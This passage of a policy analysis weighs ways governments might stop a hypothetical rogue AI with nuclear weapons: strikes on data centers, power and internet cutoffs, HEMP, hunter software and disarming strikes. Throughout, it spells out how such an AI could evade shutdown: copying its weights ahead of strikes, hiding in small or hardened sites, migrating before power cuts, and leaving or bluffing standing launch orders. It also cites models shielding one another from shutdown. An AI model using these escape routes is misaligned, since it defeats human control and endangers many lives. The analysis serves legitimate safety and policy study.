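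On September 15, more than six months after the first strike, Amazon said it couldn't restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE. Customers permanently lost any data they had kept only at those sites. Amazon was still working on two other sites in the UAE. Most customers who had used the UAE sites were already running again elsewhere, from backups or from data they had managed to copy out, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026).

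A few cheap conventional weapons can put a modern data center out of action for half a year or more. The same attacks did much less damage to the software and data running there. Most of the customers whose software and data survived were ordinary businesses, many of which had presumably never planned for a war. A rogue AI that expected an attack would have strong reason to copy itself elsewhere first.

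The damage was also local. Iran hit sites in two of AWS's 39 regions. Chan points out that the attacks caused only limited disruption in the area, while earlier faults in AWS software had caused outages around the world. Mike Chapple, an IT professor at the University of Notre Dame, told Chan that Amazon could lose a single data center with little effect, but losing several in one zone could leave too little capacity for all the work.

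### Surviving copies and surviving capacity

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 50 sites each hold a copy of the weights and the machines to run it. A strike on any one site has a 95% chance of destroying it, and the outcomes are independent, meaning that a failure at one site makes a failure at another no more likely. The government eradicates the AI only if every strike succeeds, and the chance of that is

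0.95^50 ≈ 0.077.

If the AI has a copy at each of 50 sites, and each site independently has a 5% chance of surviving the strike, the chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. But on average only 2.5 sites would survive, leaving the AI with 5% of its capacity if all the sites are the same size.

Hitting each site more than once helps a great deal, as long as each strike has its own independent 95% chance.

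| Strikes on each site | Chance of destroying the site | Chance that some copy survives | Average capacity left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 92% | 5% |
| 2 | 99.75% | 12% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 99.99% | 0.6% | 0.01% |

A large air force could manage 150 strikes, but the extra strikes only make up for chance failures, such as a missile that breaks down or goes astray. If there is a fifty-first site that nobody has put on the list, a copy of the AI survives however many weapons the government fires at the other fifty.

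Destroying 95% of the AI's compute would greatly reduce what it could do over the following year, but might not reduce what it could do in the following hour. It could run only about a twentieth as many agents, which would slow its research, its hacking and its dealings with the humans who work for it. But sending a launch order takes almost no compute. If the AI in the invented case still has a working link to its remaining weapons, or a person beside them who will obey it, two servers are enough to use them.

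The AI would also try to rebuild. The world's AI compute has grown by a factor of 3.3 per year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. At that rate, an AI with 5% of its former capacity would need two and a half years to recover fully. It would probably take longer, because the AI would have to get its chips from people who were hunting it, although it could go faster if it broke into machines that others had already built. Barnett and colleagues recommend strict identity checks at cloud providers, financial services and online work platforms, to make it harder for an AI to rent computers or hire people. These checks would matter a lot after a strike, when the few surviving copies would need more computers.

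### Why the strikes would not be independent

Separate data centers can fail together. AWS placed its zones apart so that one accident wouldn't disable them all, but an attack disabled two of its three UAE zones in a single day. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* concludes that backup sites in the same region offer limited protection against physical destruction. Sites can also fail together because they share a power grid, a cable route or a supplier of spare parts.

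If the data centers share weaknesses, the government is more likely to destroy every copy of the AI. In the extreme case, where all 50 strikes succeed or fail together, there is a 95% chance that no copy survives and a 5% chance that all of them do. The average capacity left is still 5%.

That second outcome is a real danger because a single failure on the attacker's side could spoil every strike at once. The government's list of data centers might be wrong, or the AI might have read the plan or tampered with the system that sends out the orders. Such a failure could also leave the government believing it had destroyed the AI when it had only destroyed some buildings.

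The assumption of independence also fails because the AI can react. A 1,000-gigabyte file takes about 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, and 80 seconds over one ten times faster. An AI that detected a missile launch on another continent could send its weights to new sites before the first warhead arrived. A slow campaign would be even worse, because each strike would warn the remaining copies. The number of sites that matters is therefore the number at the end of the attack, which may be larger than the number at the start.

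### Hidden, buried and orbital machines

Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellite images can easily reveal undeclared data centers. This is plausible for large ones, which need as much power as a city and give off most of it as heat, but satellite images would not reveal two servers in the back of a warehouse. Smuggling shows how easily governments lose track of chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI compute in the country. By the earlier arithmetic, that many chips could run some 41,000 copies of the invented model.

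An AI might not need a data center. Barnett and colleagues think that shutting down AIs is technically fairly simple if they are confined to data centers, but may be impossible if they have spread widely across personal computers. A model of the size assumed here wouldn't fit on a home computer, so the AI would have to use a smaller version of itself or split the work among many machines, which would be slow. Either would weaken the AI, but it could still be able to send messages. Nobody could bomb every home with a gaming computer, and their suggestions for this case, such as turning off parts of the power grid, have little to do with striking buildings.

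Burying a data center protects it but does not hide it. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that anyone could bury a leading AI project's data centers. Construction would take three to five times as long, and total spending could reach several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the site and adding chips later would also be difficult. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, repeats that the sites are too large and too hot to put underground easily.

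In response to the Gulf strikes, the UAE is quietly revising its plan for a 5-gigawatt AI project, one of the largest outside the United States, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). It intends to build a scattered network of smaller, hardened sites instead of a single ten-square-mile campus near Abu Dhabi, as Stan reported in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (2026). Warner's *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (2026) lists the project among those under consideration for burial.

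Hendrycks and colleagues' argument is about one enormous machine for training, so these plans don't refute it. But the plans suggest that ordinary wars will lead countries to build the kind of computing that is hardest to strike. The UAE is protecting its investment from Iran, but a rogue AI that got into the finished network would have the same protection.

Suppose that 5 of the 50 sites in the illustration are hardened underground sites, and that a strike on each of those has only a 50% chance of working. The chance that at least one copy of the AI survives then rises from 92% to 99.7%, and the average capacity left nearly doubles, to 9.5%. Nuclear weapons would also have their greatest advantage over conventional ones at these sites.

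At the end of 2025, there was very little computing hardware in orbit, and no frontier model could have run on it. In November of that year, the startup Starcloud launched a satellite with a single Nvidia H100, whose 80 gigabytes of memory could hold less than a tenth of the hypothetical model. Google was planning to launch two test satellites in early 2027, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million computing satellites.

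If large orbital data centers are built, anyone with a good radar will be able to track them, but only a few countries have shown that they can destroy a satellite, and the debris would threaten other satellites. An orbital data center must also communicate with ground stations, so blocking its signals might be easier than shooting it down. In an estimate of how many copies of the AI would survive, it would be similar to a buried data center, because its location would be known but it would be much less likely to be destroyed than an ordinary one.

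### The escalation ladder in "Superintelligence Strategy"

In the best-known proposal for attacking AI data centers, states attack one another's projects. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that if one great power looked close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks, its rivals would sabotage the project. They would fear that the power would either control such a system or lose control of it. Since every state could expect this sabotage, none would race ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

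It sets out a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. Spying on AI developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as stealing weights, quietly spoiling training runs or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants, and the deletion of code.
4. Physical attacks on data centers or their power plants.
5. Wider hostilities, with attacks on many data centers or threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

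Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, because less severe steps on the escalation ladder would usually be enough. They want rivals to discuss the ladder openly, so that none of them mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war, and they advise building data centers far from cities.

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is less sure that any of this would happen. His paper *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* treats the United States as the leader and China as the threatened country, and divides the argument into three claims. The first is that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless (he gives this about 70%). The second is that China would then act and delay the American project by at least six months (60%). The third is that the United States would then back down rather than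 risk a world war (60%). Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three hold.

Delaney's own escalation ladder is longer. It goes from cyberattacks and deniable sabotage to the assassination of researchers, then conventional missile strikes, then tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure. The top step is nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which would destroy electronics across the continental United States. He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before.

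Delaney also lists objections. China might hold back because it feared retaliation or expected to catch up anyway. There is no clear red line, since a project becomes dangerous gradually and the leader can advance in small steps. Physical attacks on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside current norms. The attacks might also fail if the leading country could continue in hardened underground data centers or spread its training over many sites. Delaney responds to this last objection that compute is currently very centralized and fairly easy to sabotage.

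Some of these objections are much weaker in the hypothetical case. A nuclear explosion is about as clear a red line as there could be, and few people would accuse a government of violating norms if it struck back at the AI responsible. The government would still have to fear retaliation from the AI and from any state whose territory its missiles hit. The law on such strikes is a separate difficulty.

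The objection about hardened and scattered computing is much stronger when the target is a rogue AI that already exists. MAIM aims to stop a project before it produces a dangerous system, and building one requires huge clusters working together. By Delaney's standard of a six-month delay, Iran's drones would have been good enough for the sites they hit. But an existing rogue AI has no training run to interrupt. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize this difference when they discuss an AI that copies itself into scattered data centers, and they warn that there may be "no wrestling back control" after the release of even one powerful system.

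A threat that fails to stop its target would also be less useful against a rogue AI than against a state. Critics led by Iskander Rehman of the RAND Corporation, which advises the US government, objected that a state loses about as much if it stops its project under threat as it does if rivals destroy the project. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if the project continues, because the state has to spend money on protection and may choose less risky methods. The same would be true of a rogue AI up to a point, since time and chips it spent on hiding would not go toward its goal, but an AI with nuclear weapons is dangerous even while it is hiding.

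Climbing the ladder slowly also works poorly against a rogue AI. Between governments, slow escalation is sensible because each step gives the other side a chance to reconsider, but an AI that can copy itself in minutes could use each step to escape. The quiet lower rungs could still help locate the copies, but a strike meant to disable the AI would then have to hit all the known sites, in every country, at nearly the same time. This is roughly why Michael Vermeer, also of RAND, set physical strikes aside when he compared ways of fighting a rogue AI. He judged that they would be hard to scale globally.

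## Cutting off power and communications

An AI needs electricity to run and a network to copy itself or send orders, so a government might try to stop it without bombing data centers. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, looked for measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effects. He examined three: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), the burst of electromagnetic energy from a nuclear explosion high above the ground; a shutdown of the global internet; and AI software that would target the rogue AI's copies.

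Vermeer considers an AI that has spread around the world and threatens the survival of the US government, but not one that holds nuclear weapons. He also leaves out local measures, such as switching off one data center, because they can't reach the whole world. Where the authorities know which sites to switch off, he thinks local measures would probably be better than a HEMP.

### How a data center gets its power

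Most data centers draw their electricity from the public grid. Transformers lower the voltage, and the current then passes through an uninterruptible power supply, whose batteries keep the computers running if the grid fails. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes these batteries as a bridge to a slower backup source, most commonly diesel generators. The batteries usually last for minutes. Operators typically store enough generator fuel for one to three days and arrange deliveries after that. If the grid operator disconnected a data center and did nothing else, a rogue AI inside could keep running for days.

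Somebody therefore has to stop the generators too, by going to the site or persuading the staff there to do it. They could also turn off the cooling. In the breakdown Song and colleagues use, cooling takes 22% of a data center's electricity and the computers take 56%. Without cooling, densely packed AI chips overheat within minutes and shut themselves down.

A growing number of sites won't need the grid. In northern Virginia a new data center can wait up to seven years for a connection, so developers are building their own power plants, mostly gas-fired. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid* lists 59 American data centers that plan to do this, with about 90 gigawatts of generating capacity in total. In mid-2026 only about 2 gigawatts of that was running, at four projects. Three quarters of it was at Colossus 1 and 2 near Memphis, the world's largest AI data center.

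Martos (2026), who tracks gas plants for Global Energy Monitor, counts much more gas capacity in development to power American data centers directly, at 189 gigawatts. Only 16.9 gigawatts of that was under construction in August, and Martos says it is nearly impossible to guess which other proposals are realistic. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) put the on-site gas capacity already running at data centers worldwide at about 2 gigawatts in March. American data centers had a total capacity of 53.7 gigawatts in 2024, according to Song and colleagues, so losing the grid would still affect nearly all of them.

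A grid operator can't cut off a data center that runs on its own private gas plant, but most such plants need a steady supply of gas through a pipeline. Earlier this year, New Mexico blocked a pipeline meant to supply a 2.45-gigawatt plant at an OpenAI and Oracle site. A government that can stop a pipeline from opening can presumably also order the operator of a running one to shut off the gas.

### Switching sites off by order

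Ordering a disconnection has big advantages over using any weapon. Engineers can practice it beforehand, it does little damage to the building, and they can reverse it if they have picked the wrong site. Texas already has part of what such an order would require. According to Thomas, a 2025 state law lets the grid operator disconnect customers that draw more than 75 megawatts when the grid is under strain. The law is meant for electricity shortages, but the same switches would work against a rogue AI.

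The main weakness of cutting power is that an AI can move to another site before it shuts down. Song and colleagues describe how data center operators can relieve a strained grid by moving computing work to another region or even another continent, and Google has tried this in a pilot project. A rogue AI could use the same method to escape a power cut, since the move would take only a few minutes and the site's batteries and generators would last longer than that. Engineers would therefore want to unplug the site's network cables before cutting its power.

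If officials knew roughly where the AI was but not which building it was in, they could black out the whole region. This would cut grid power to hidden machines, such as those in the back of a warehouse, as well as to known data centers. But the best-equipped data centers have backup generators and would keep running for days after homes lost power. A generator on a trailer can also supply the power that one copy of the AI needs, which is about 20 kilowatts.

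An order also works only where people obey it. The United States could order a large share of the world's AI compute switched off, but it would need other governments to switch off the rest, and Vermeer wanted measures that didn't depend on them.

### What a HEMP does

A HEMP comes from a nuclear weapon exploding about 75 to 300 kilometers above the ground, too high for the blast or heat to do much harm below. The explosion releases gamma rays, which knock electrons loose from the air. The Earth's magnetic field bends the paths of these electrons, which makes them give off a powerful burst of radio energy. Engineers call this fast part of the pulse E1.

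The fast part of an electromagnetic pulse, E1, peaks in about 2.5 billionths of a second, according to Horton's *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview* (2019). Horton led the pulse research at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that does much of the American power industry's research. The intermediate part, E2, resembles nearby lightning, and Horton expects it to have no effect on the transmission system. The slow part, E3, can last for minutes and resembles a severe solar storm.

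The two harmful parts act on different things. E1 is intense and brief, and it damages electronics by inducing a voltage in anything that conducts. Vermeer takes the usual benchmark of 50,000 volts per meter for the strongest field on the ground. A piece of metal one centimeter long would pick up

50,000 volts per meter × 0.01 meters = 500 volts,

which could permanently damage small components connected to it. Longer wires pick up more.

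The E3 field is about a million times weaker, at tens of volts per kilometer, so it doesn't affect chips directly. But over a 300-kilometer power line, a field of 35 volts per kilometer adds up to about 10,000 volts, which drives a slowly changing current through the transformers at each end. Transformers are built for current that changes direction many times a second, so this current saturates their iron cores, which makes them overheat and can cause the grid's voltage to collapse.

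Buildings provide a good deal of protection against E1. Vermeer notes that a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field inside about tenfold, so the same centimeter of metal would pick up 50 volts instead of 500. Concrete and masonry shield less, but still significantly. Many data centers are large windowless boxes, so they may be fairly well shielded even though few were designed to be. Davis, in *Electromagnetic pulse and its threat to data centers*, reports that most operators neither include the pulse in their risk assessments nor have any protection against it.

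An electromagnetic pulse can also enter a data center through its power cables. EPRI distinguishes between the field that hits equipment directly and the surge that travels along cables connected to it. Fiber-optic lines don't conduct electricity, but power cables do, and they run out through the wall to equipment in the open. The pulse might therefore wreck the transformers and cooling units outside without damaging the chips. That would also shut down the data center until somebody replaced the damaged equipment.

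### How many bursts it would take

Vermeer's figures suggest that a single high-altitude burst would not be enough to black out a continent by damaging electronics, contrary to what is often said. One burst can expose more than a million square kilometers to some E1, but the field is less than half its peak strength over most of that area. It exceeds three quarters of the peak over only about 100,000 square kilometers, roughly the size of Kentucky.

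Detonating the weapon higher up doesn't solve this. The 2010 study that Vermeer relies on, by Savage, Gilbert and Radasky of the engineering firm Metatech, found that E1 is usually strongest for bursts below 100 kilometers. Pulses from higher bursts cover more ground but are weaker.

The contiguous United States has an area of about 8 million square kilometers, so covering it with strong fields would take around

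8,000,000 / 100,000 = 80 bursts.

Vermeer estimates 50 to 100 bursts, allowing for some uncertainty. Covering a tenth of the world's land, about 15 million square kilometers, would take 150. The bursts couldn't all happen at once, because each one disturbs the upper atmosphere in a way that weakens the next. Nobody knows how long the gaps would have to be, but any gap of more than a few minutes would give the AI time to copy itself out of places not yet hit.

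### Vermeer's conditions for using one

Vermeer argues that a HEMP would make sense only if four things were true:

1. The pulse would damage or disrupt enough of the equipment on which the AI depends.
2. The government had enough suitable weapons and could deliver them to the right places.
3. The attack would do more harm to the AI's ability to reach its goals than to people's ability to keep fighting it.
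4. Other nuclear states would not mistake the explosions for an attack on them and strike back.

The number of weapons is the easiest of these to assess. Vermeer assumes that a government could find enough for a short list of targets, such as all the data centers in one country, but a worldwide pulse would probably take hundreds. For a short list, though, a government could instead use conventional missiles or ask the power company to cut the electricity. A HEMP is most useful against machines that nobody can locate, which also require the most weapons.

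Predicting whether the pulse would break enough equipment is much harder. Vermeer thinks there is no practical way to find out without setting one off, because the result depends on shielding, the length and direction of every wire, and the surge protection inside each device.

### The evidence on damage

The best-known evidence comes from Starfish Prime, an American test in July 1962. A 1.4-megaton weapon exploded 400 kilometers above the Pacific, near Johnston Atoll, and some streetlights went out in Hawaii. Vittitoe (1989), in *Did High-Altitude EMP Cause the Hawaiian Streetlight Incident?*, calculated that the pulse would have induced a voltage in one of the failed circuits about equal to that needed to blow the fuse. This fits what happened, since only about 30 strings of lights failed, or 1% of those on Oahu. None of the bulbs were damaged.

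The damage to Honolulu's streetlights is weak evidence about the effects of a modern attack. The city was 1,445 kilometers from the burst, far from the strongest fields, and Hawaii had very few computers to damage in 1962. The damage in space was more serious. Starfish Prime harmed at least a third of the 24 satellites then in orbit, according to the American Physical Society (APS). More than 10,000 satellites are now in orbit, and a government fighting a rogue AI would be using many of them.

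The most thorough public study of the grid is still EPRI (2019), which drew on three years of laboratory tests and modeling. EPRI found that a single high-altitude burst could cause a regional blackout but not a nationwide one, and would do minimal damage to large transformers. The digital relays that detect faults on the grid mostly withstood the field itself, but surges arriving through their cables could damage them. EPRI expected recovery to take about as long as after other large blackouts if utilities had already installed protection against E1.

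More than 60 power companies helped pay for EPRI's study, and they would have to pay for any protection it recommended. OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019), which grew out of a meeting of nearly 200 military, government, academic and industry experts, reviewed the study's strengths and weaknesses and offered counterpoints. One reason for caution is that the E1 scenario in Horton's slides is a burst at 200 kilometers, well above the height that produces the strongest fields, but EPRI also tested a peak of 50,000 volts per meter, the same as Vermeer's benchmark.

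In EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, Horton said the study had looked only at the transmission system, whereas a real pulse "would hit everything". Recovery depends heavily on power plants. Hydroelectric plants are usually the first step in restarting a grid after a regional blackout, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL), which has studied the risk to them. The laboratory also found a newer weakness in the inverters that connect solar panels, wind turbines and batteries to the grid.

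EPRI's *Updated Late-Time High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (E3 HEMP) Transformer Thermal Assessment* (2022) re-examined the slow pulse using many more models of how transformers heat up. It simulated one burst over each of 11 places. In the worst case, 49 large transformers were at risk of damage with a field map from Los Alamos National Laboratory, and 8 with a map based on government and commission data. The second map had the stronger peak, but the Los Alamos field covered a much larger area. Both results assume that the grid stays up throughout, which is the worst case for overheating. EPRI concluded that one burst was unlikely to destroy hundreds of transformers at once, but it didn't examine how losing 49 would affect the grid.

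*Development of Bayesian Component Failure Models in E1 HEMP Grid Analysis* (2024) says that the extent of the grid's vulnerability is "not well known". Researchers at American national laboratories and Texas A&M are building a model of the whole grid under both kinds of pulse. A government that used a HEMP against an AI would be relying on a weapon whose effects on the grid its own experts can't reliably predict.

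### Who would suffer more

Suppose the pulse works roughly as EPRI expects. The grid fails across a region, the transformers mostly survive, and most computers inside metal or concrete buildings are undamaged. If their generators' controls still work, the data centers switch to backup power and the AI keeps running for days. The people hunting it have lost power, many of their phones and perhaps some of their satellites.

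This is why Vermeer's condition about relative harm is so hard to meet. He warns that if the AI could recover from backups, or had robots that the pulse didn't affect, crippling human infrastructure would be "extremely counterproductive". In the invented case, the AI's remaining weapons are a further problem. Armed forces protect many of their important systems against the pulse, so a missile seized from a state's arsenal might be among the last things to stop working.

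Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all four of his conditions would hold, especially if the pulse had to cover the whole world, and he concludes that a HEMP may not be a viable option. He still allows it as a last resort. Barnett and colleagues mention pulse weapons only as something to research for use against an AI that has spread beyond data centers.

Where the government has the authority, it can order power and communications to be disconnected, which would have much the same effect as a HEMP with more certainty and much less damage. The case for a HEMP therefore depends on the AI being somewhere that the government can't identify or can't give orders. If that place is in a foreign country, the government would be setting off nuclear weapons over people who had not attacked it.

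### Shutting down the internet

Cutting communications would leave the AI running but make it harder for copies to spread or work together. Current models already run across several data centers, as Vox pointed out in an article on Vermeer's work, so stopping a rogue one might mean shutting down large parts of the internet.

In January 2011, Egypt's government took nearly the whole country offline by ordering a handful of internet providers to stop service. The global internet depends on many more companies, and no single government can give orders to all of them. Vermeer considers three parts of the internet that a government might target instead: the routes that messages take, the directory of domain names, and the physical places where networks connect.

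Routing comes first because everything else depends on it. The internet consists of about 200,000 networks, owned by organizations such as phone companies, universities and cloud providers. Each network announces which addresses it can reach to its neighbors, which pass this on, and messages hop from network to network along the resulting routes. A few very large companies, called Tier 1 providers, form the backbone and can reach the entire internet through agreements to exchange traffic for free. If they all stopped announcing their routes at once, Vermeer expects that nearly all of the internet would become unreachable.

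The US government would have to get almost all Tier 1 internet providers to act at the same moment. Most of them are probably based abroad, and no official list of them exists. The American providers alone might be able to cut the country off from the rest of the world, which would at least separate the copies of the AI inside the country from those outside. Even if every Tier 1 provider took part, smaller networks would still be linked to one another, and Vermeer thinks a very capable AI might piece together new routes through systems it controlled. Automatic monitoring at other companies might also treat the shutdown as a fault and try to undo it.

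Another option is to turn off the domain name system, which translates website names into the numbers computers use to find each other. Its 13 root servers are run by 12 organizations through nearly 2,000 machines around the world. Nine of those organizations have their headquarters in the United States, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer considers this perhaps the more tractable option because all four countries are allies.

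Shutting down the root servers of the internet's address directory would probably do little to an AI. Computers all over the internet keep temporary copies of the directory, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. In that time, the AI could save the numerical addresses it needed. It could then do without the directory, but most people would be unable to find anything online.

The remaining possibility is to cut the physical connections between networks. Networks meet at internet exchange points, which are buildings where many companies plug into each other's equipment. Undersea cables carry more than 99% of traffic between continents. Vermeer cites counts of 1,000 to 1,500 exchange points and more than 600 cables, some still in planning. But traffic is heavily concentrated. According to a 2016 estimate, 50 to 70% of all internet traffic passed through a group of data centers in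 Loudoun County, Virginia. Vermeer thinks losing the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would disrupt most of the world's traffic.

Disconnecting all of them would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and near-unanimous agreement among governments. Even then, satellites would still carry messages between continents, and connections within each country would survive. Large technology companies also have private links, including undersea cables, that bypass the public exchange points. Vermeer calls a complete physical shutdown impossible in any useful amount of time.

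A partial shutdown could still help, because copying an AI takes far more bandwidth than communicating with it. If the only remaining link were a 100-megabit-per-second satellite connection, sending the 1,000-gigabyte model assumed earlier would take about 22 hours instead of 13 minutes. A short order to a person or another machine would still arrive in a fraction of a second. A shutdown that removed 99% of an AI's communications might therefore greatly slow its spread but hardly affect its ability to give orders. It also would not stop a human helper from carrying the weights across town on a hard drive.

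Vermeer stresses that even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and delete the existing copies, and organize this without the internet. He would rather governments and companies agree on procedures in advance than improvise them during a crisis.

### Isolating an AI that has nuclear weapons

In the invented case, stopping the AI from using its remaining weapons is more urgent than stopping it from spreading. Whether isolation helps depends on how the AI controls those weapons.

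Cutting communications would work best if the AI sends its orders from a distant data center. A government that cut every path between the data center and the weapon would disarm the AI, at least until it found another path. But a national arsenal is not on the open internet, so the AI would probably be controlling a warhead through people at the site or through equipment it had installed there. The government might then be cutting a link to a human accomplice rather than to a missile. That could also help, because someone who was being paid or threatened over the phone might give up after a few days of silence, particularly if the authorities were offering an amnesty by radio.

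A copy of the AI might also be running beside the weapon, where it could order a launch without any outside connection. Isolating that copy would not stop it from launching, and would prevent the government from negotiating with it or telling it about a deal reached elsewhere. If the copy could no longer hear from the others, it might conclude that a strike had destroyed them.

The worst possibility is that the AI has left standing orders to launch if contact is lost. Britain has had a similar arrangement for decades. Each prime minister writes letters to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, with instructions for what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The commanders are to open them only if they can no longer reach anyone at home. An AI could give similar instructions to a person or to a simple program with a timer, in which case a complete internet shutdown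 would trigger a launch.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let h be the chance that the AI launches another weapon if the government leaves the network alone. Let r be the chance that it needs a remote link to launch, so that isolation disarms it, and let d be the chance that silence triggers a launch. In all other cases, the AI has local control and isolation changes nothing. The risk of another launch after a shutdown is then

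d + (1 − r − d) × h,

and this is lower than h only if

d × (1 − h) < r × h.

A government that sees a 30% chance of another launch and a 50% chance that the AI needs a remote link should shut down the network only if it puts the chance of standing orders below about 21%. If the chance that the AI needs a remote link is only 20%, the limit falls to under 9%. These numbers are invented, and a real government would have very little basis for choosing its own. But standing orders are easy to give, so a government could hardly assume that the chance of them was close to zero.

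The formula also favors the government, because it assumes a complete and immediate shutdown, which none of Vermeer's methods would achieve. An AI that noticed its connections failing one by one might launch before it lost the last of them, even if it had left no standing orders. It might also claim to have left such orders. The government couldn't easily tell whether this was true, and the claim alone might be enough to protect the network.

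Cutting off electricity raises the same problem. A copy that loses power stops sending signals, and anything that relies on those signals cannot distinguish a power cut from a missile strike. Isolation is safest after the government has found the weapons and knows how they receive orders, but by then it might be able to deal with the weapons directly.

### Sending software after the copies

Vermeer's last option is to fight the AI with other AI software, which could spread through the same networks and leave the machines intact. He imagines two kinds of program.

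One option, which Vermeer credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, is "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves onto any machine the rogue AI might use and waste the machine's computing power on pointless calculations. They would only have to crowd the AI out, not recognize or defeat it. But they would have to change themselves as they spread to keep up with an intelligent opponent, and they might be hard to remove afterward. Vermeer would like them to include an off-switch, but he points out that the rogue AI might discover the switch and use it.

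The other is a "hunter/killer AI", which would search for the rogue AI's copies and delete them. Its owners could give it whole data centers to run on, while the rogue AI might be running on whatever machines it had broken into. Vermeer thinks this advantage might make up for the restrictions that people would put on the hunter to keep control of it.

Vermeer isn't confident that it would. A hunter needs enough freedom to beat an opponent that has no restrictions, while remaining under human control, and he suspects that no system could do both. The Berkeley and Santa Cruz experiment, in which models protected one another from shutdown, gives some reason for concern, because a hunter's entire job would be to shut down other models.

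Hunter software needs the internet to reach its targets, so Vermeer suggests releasing it first and restricting the network afterward, to keep surviving copies of the AI from spreading again. But the AI could also use the network while it stayed open. And the hunters couldn't reach a copy running beside a warhead with no outside connection, which is the copy that matters most in the invented case.

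Vermeer considers software relatively more likely to work than a HEMP or an internet shutdown, but he calls the idea highly speculative and warns that it could leave governments with a second AI they couldn't control. Against an AI with nuclear weapons, the software would also have to delete the copies very quickly. If it deleted them one at a time, the remaining copies would notice, and any that could still send an order might use a weapon before being deleted.

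## Striking the AI's weapons instead of the AI

Nuclear weapons are the only kind of target that a rogue AI would have in common with a nuclear-armed state. An AI can send its weights to another continent in minutes, but it can't copy a warhead. If a government destroyed, recaptured or disconnected all the AI's remaining weapons, the AI couldn't carry out its nuclear threat, even if it was still running somewhere in the world. It might look for more weapons, but that would take time and probably human help.

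Striking the AI but not its weapons is riskier, because the AI may have left standing orders to launch. The Soviet Union built a command system called Perimetr on this principle. Austin Long of MIT describes it as semi-automated in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Once someone had switched it on, it would enable a launch if certain conditions held, without further action by Soviet leaders. Other countries prepare for the loss of their leaders by naming successors or letting lower commanders decide. The Soviet Union had no clear succession, and its civilians and military didn't trust each other enough to delegate. A rogue AI that had bribed or threatened people into helping it would have similar reasons not to leave the launch decision to them.

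Some strategists want an American equivalent. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a paper on automated nuclear systems, quotes Lowther and McGiffin, who argued in 2019 that the United States may need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". An AI that took over an arsenal with such a system would already have some of the standing orders it needed to use the weapons.

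### What a disarming strike has to do

A disarming strike aims to leave an enemy with no nuclear weapons it can use. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described three ways to stop a nuclear power from retaliating. An attacker can destroy the whole arsenal at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defenses that can stop whatever survives. A government could combine all three.

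The strikes have to land almost together, because the AI may fire any weapon that survives the first few minutes. Govind Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* considers how one superpower might disarm another in the 2030s. Missiles from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under 10 minutes, while leaders would need 15 or more to assess the warning and order a counterstrike. A rogue AI that detected the missiles and controlled its weapons directly could order a launch within seconds, which would remove most of the time that Pimpale's attacker relies on. But the AI might have no warning unless it had broken into someone's satellites or radars, and those don't detect soldiers arriving by road.

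Pimpale also thinks such an attack would be easiest as a surprise in peacetime, when most weapons are in known silos, ports, airfields and garrisons. A government in the hypothetical scenario has lost that advantage, because the AI has already used one weapon and will expect retaliation.

### How good the odds need to be

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the AI has 10 weapons left and that each strike has a 90% chance of destroying its target. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 10 is

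0.9^10 ≈ 0.35,

and on average one weapon survives. For a 90% chance of destroying all 10, the government needs about 99% against each, because 0.99^10 is about 0.90. The table shows the chance of destroying every weapon for reserves of different sizes.

| Chance against each weapon | 3 weapons | 10 weapons | 30 weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 4% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 21% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 74% |

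Losing 90% of its compute would make an AI much weaker, but it could still destroy a city after losing 90% of its warheads. Whether odds like these would justify a strike depends on what the AI would do with a surviving weapon.

As with data centers, a second strike makes up only for random failures. Let f be the chance that a weapon is where the government thinks it is, and k the chance that a strike destroys a weapon that is there. The chance of destroying each weapon is f × k. If f is 1 and k is 0.9, a second independent shot raises k to 0.99, which gives the government its 90% chance of destroying all 10 weapons. If k is 1 and f is 0.9, the second shot hits the same wrong location as the first, and the chance of destroying all 10 stays at 35%.

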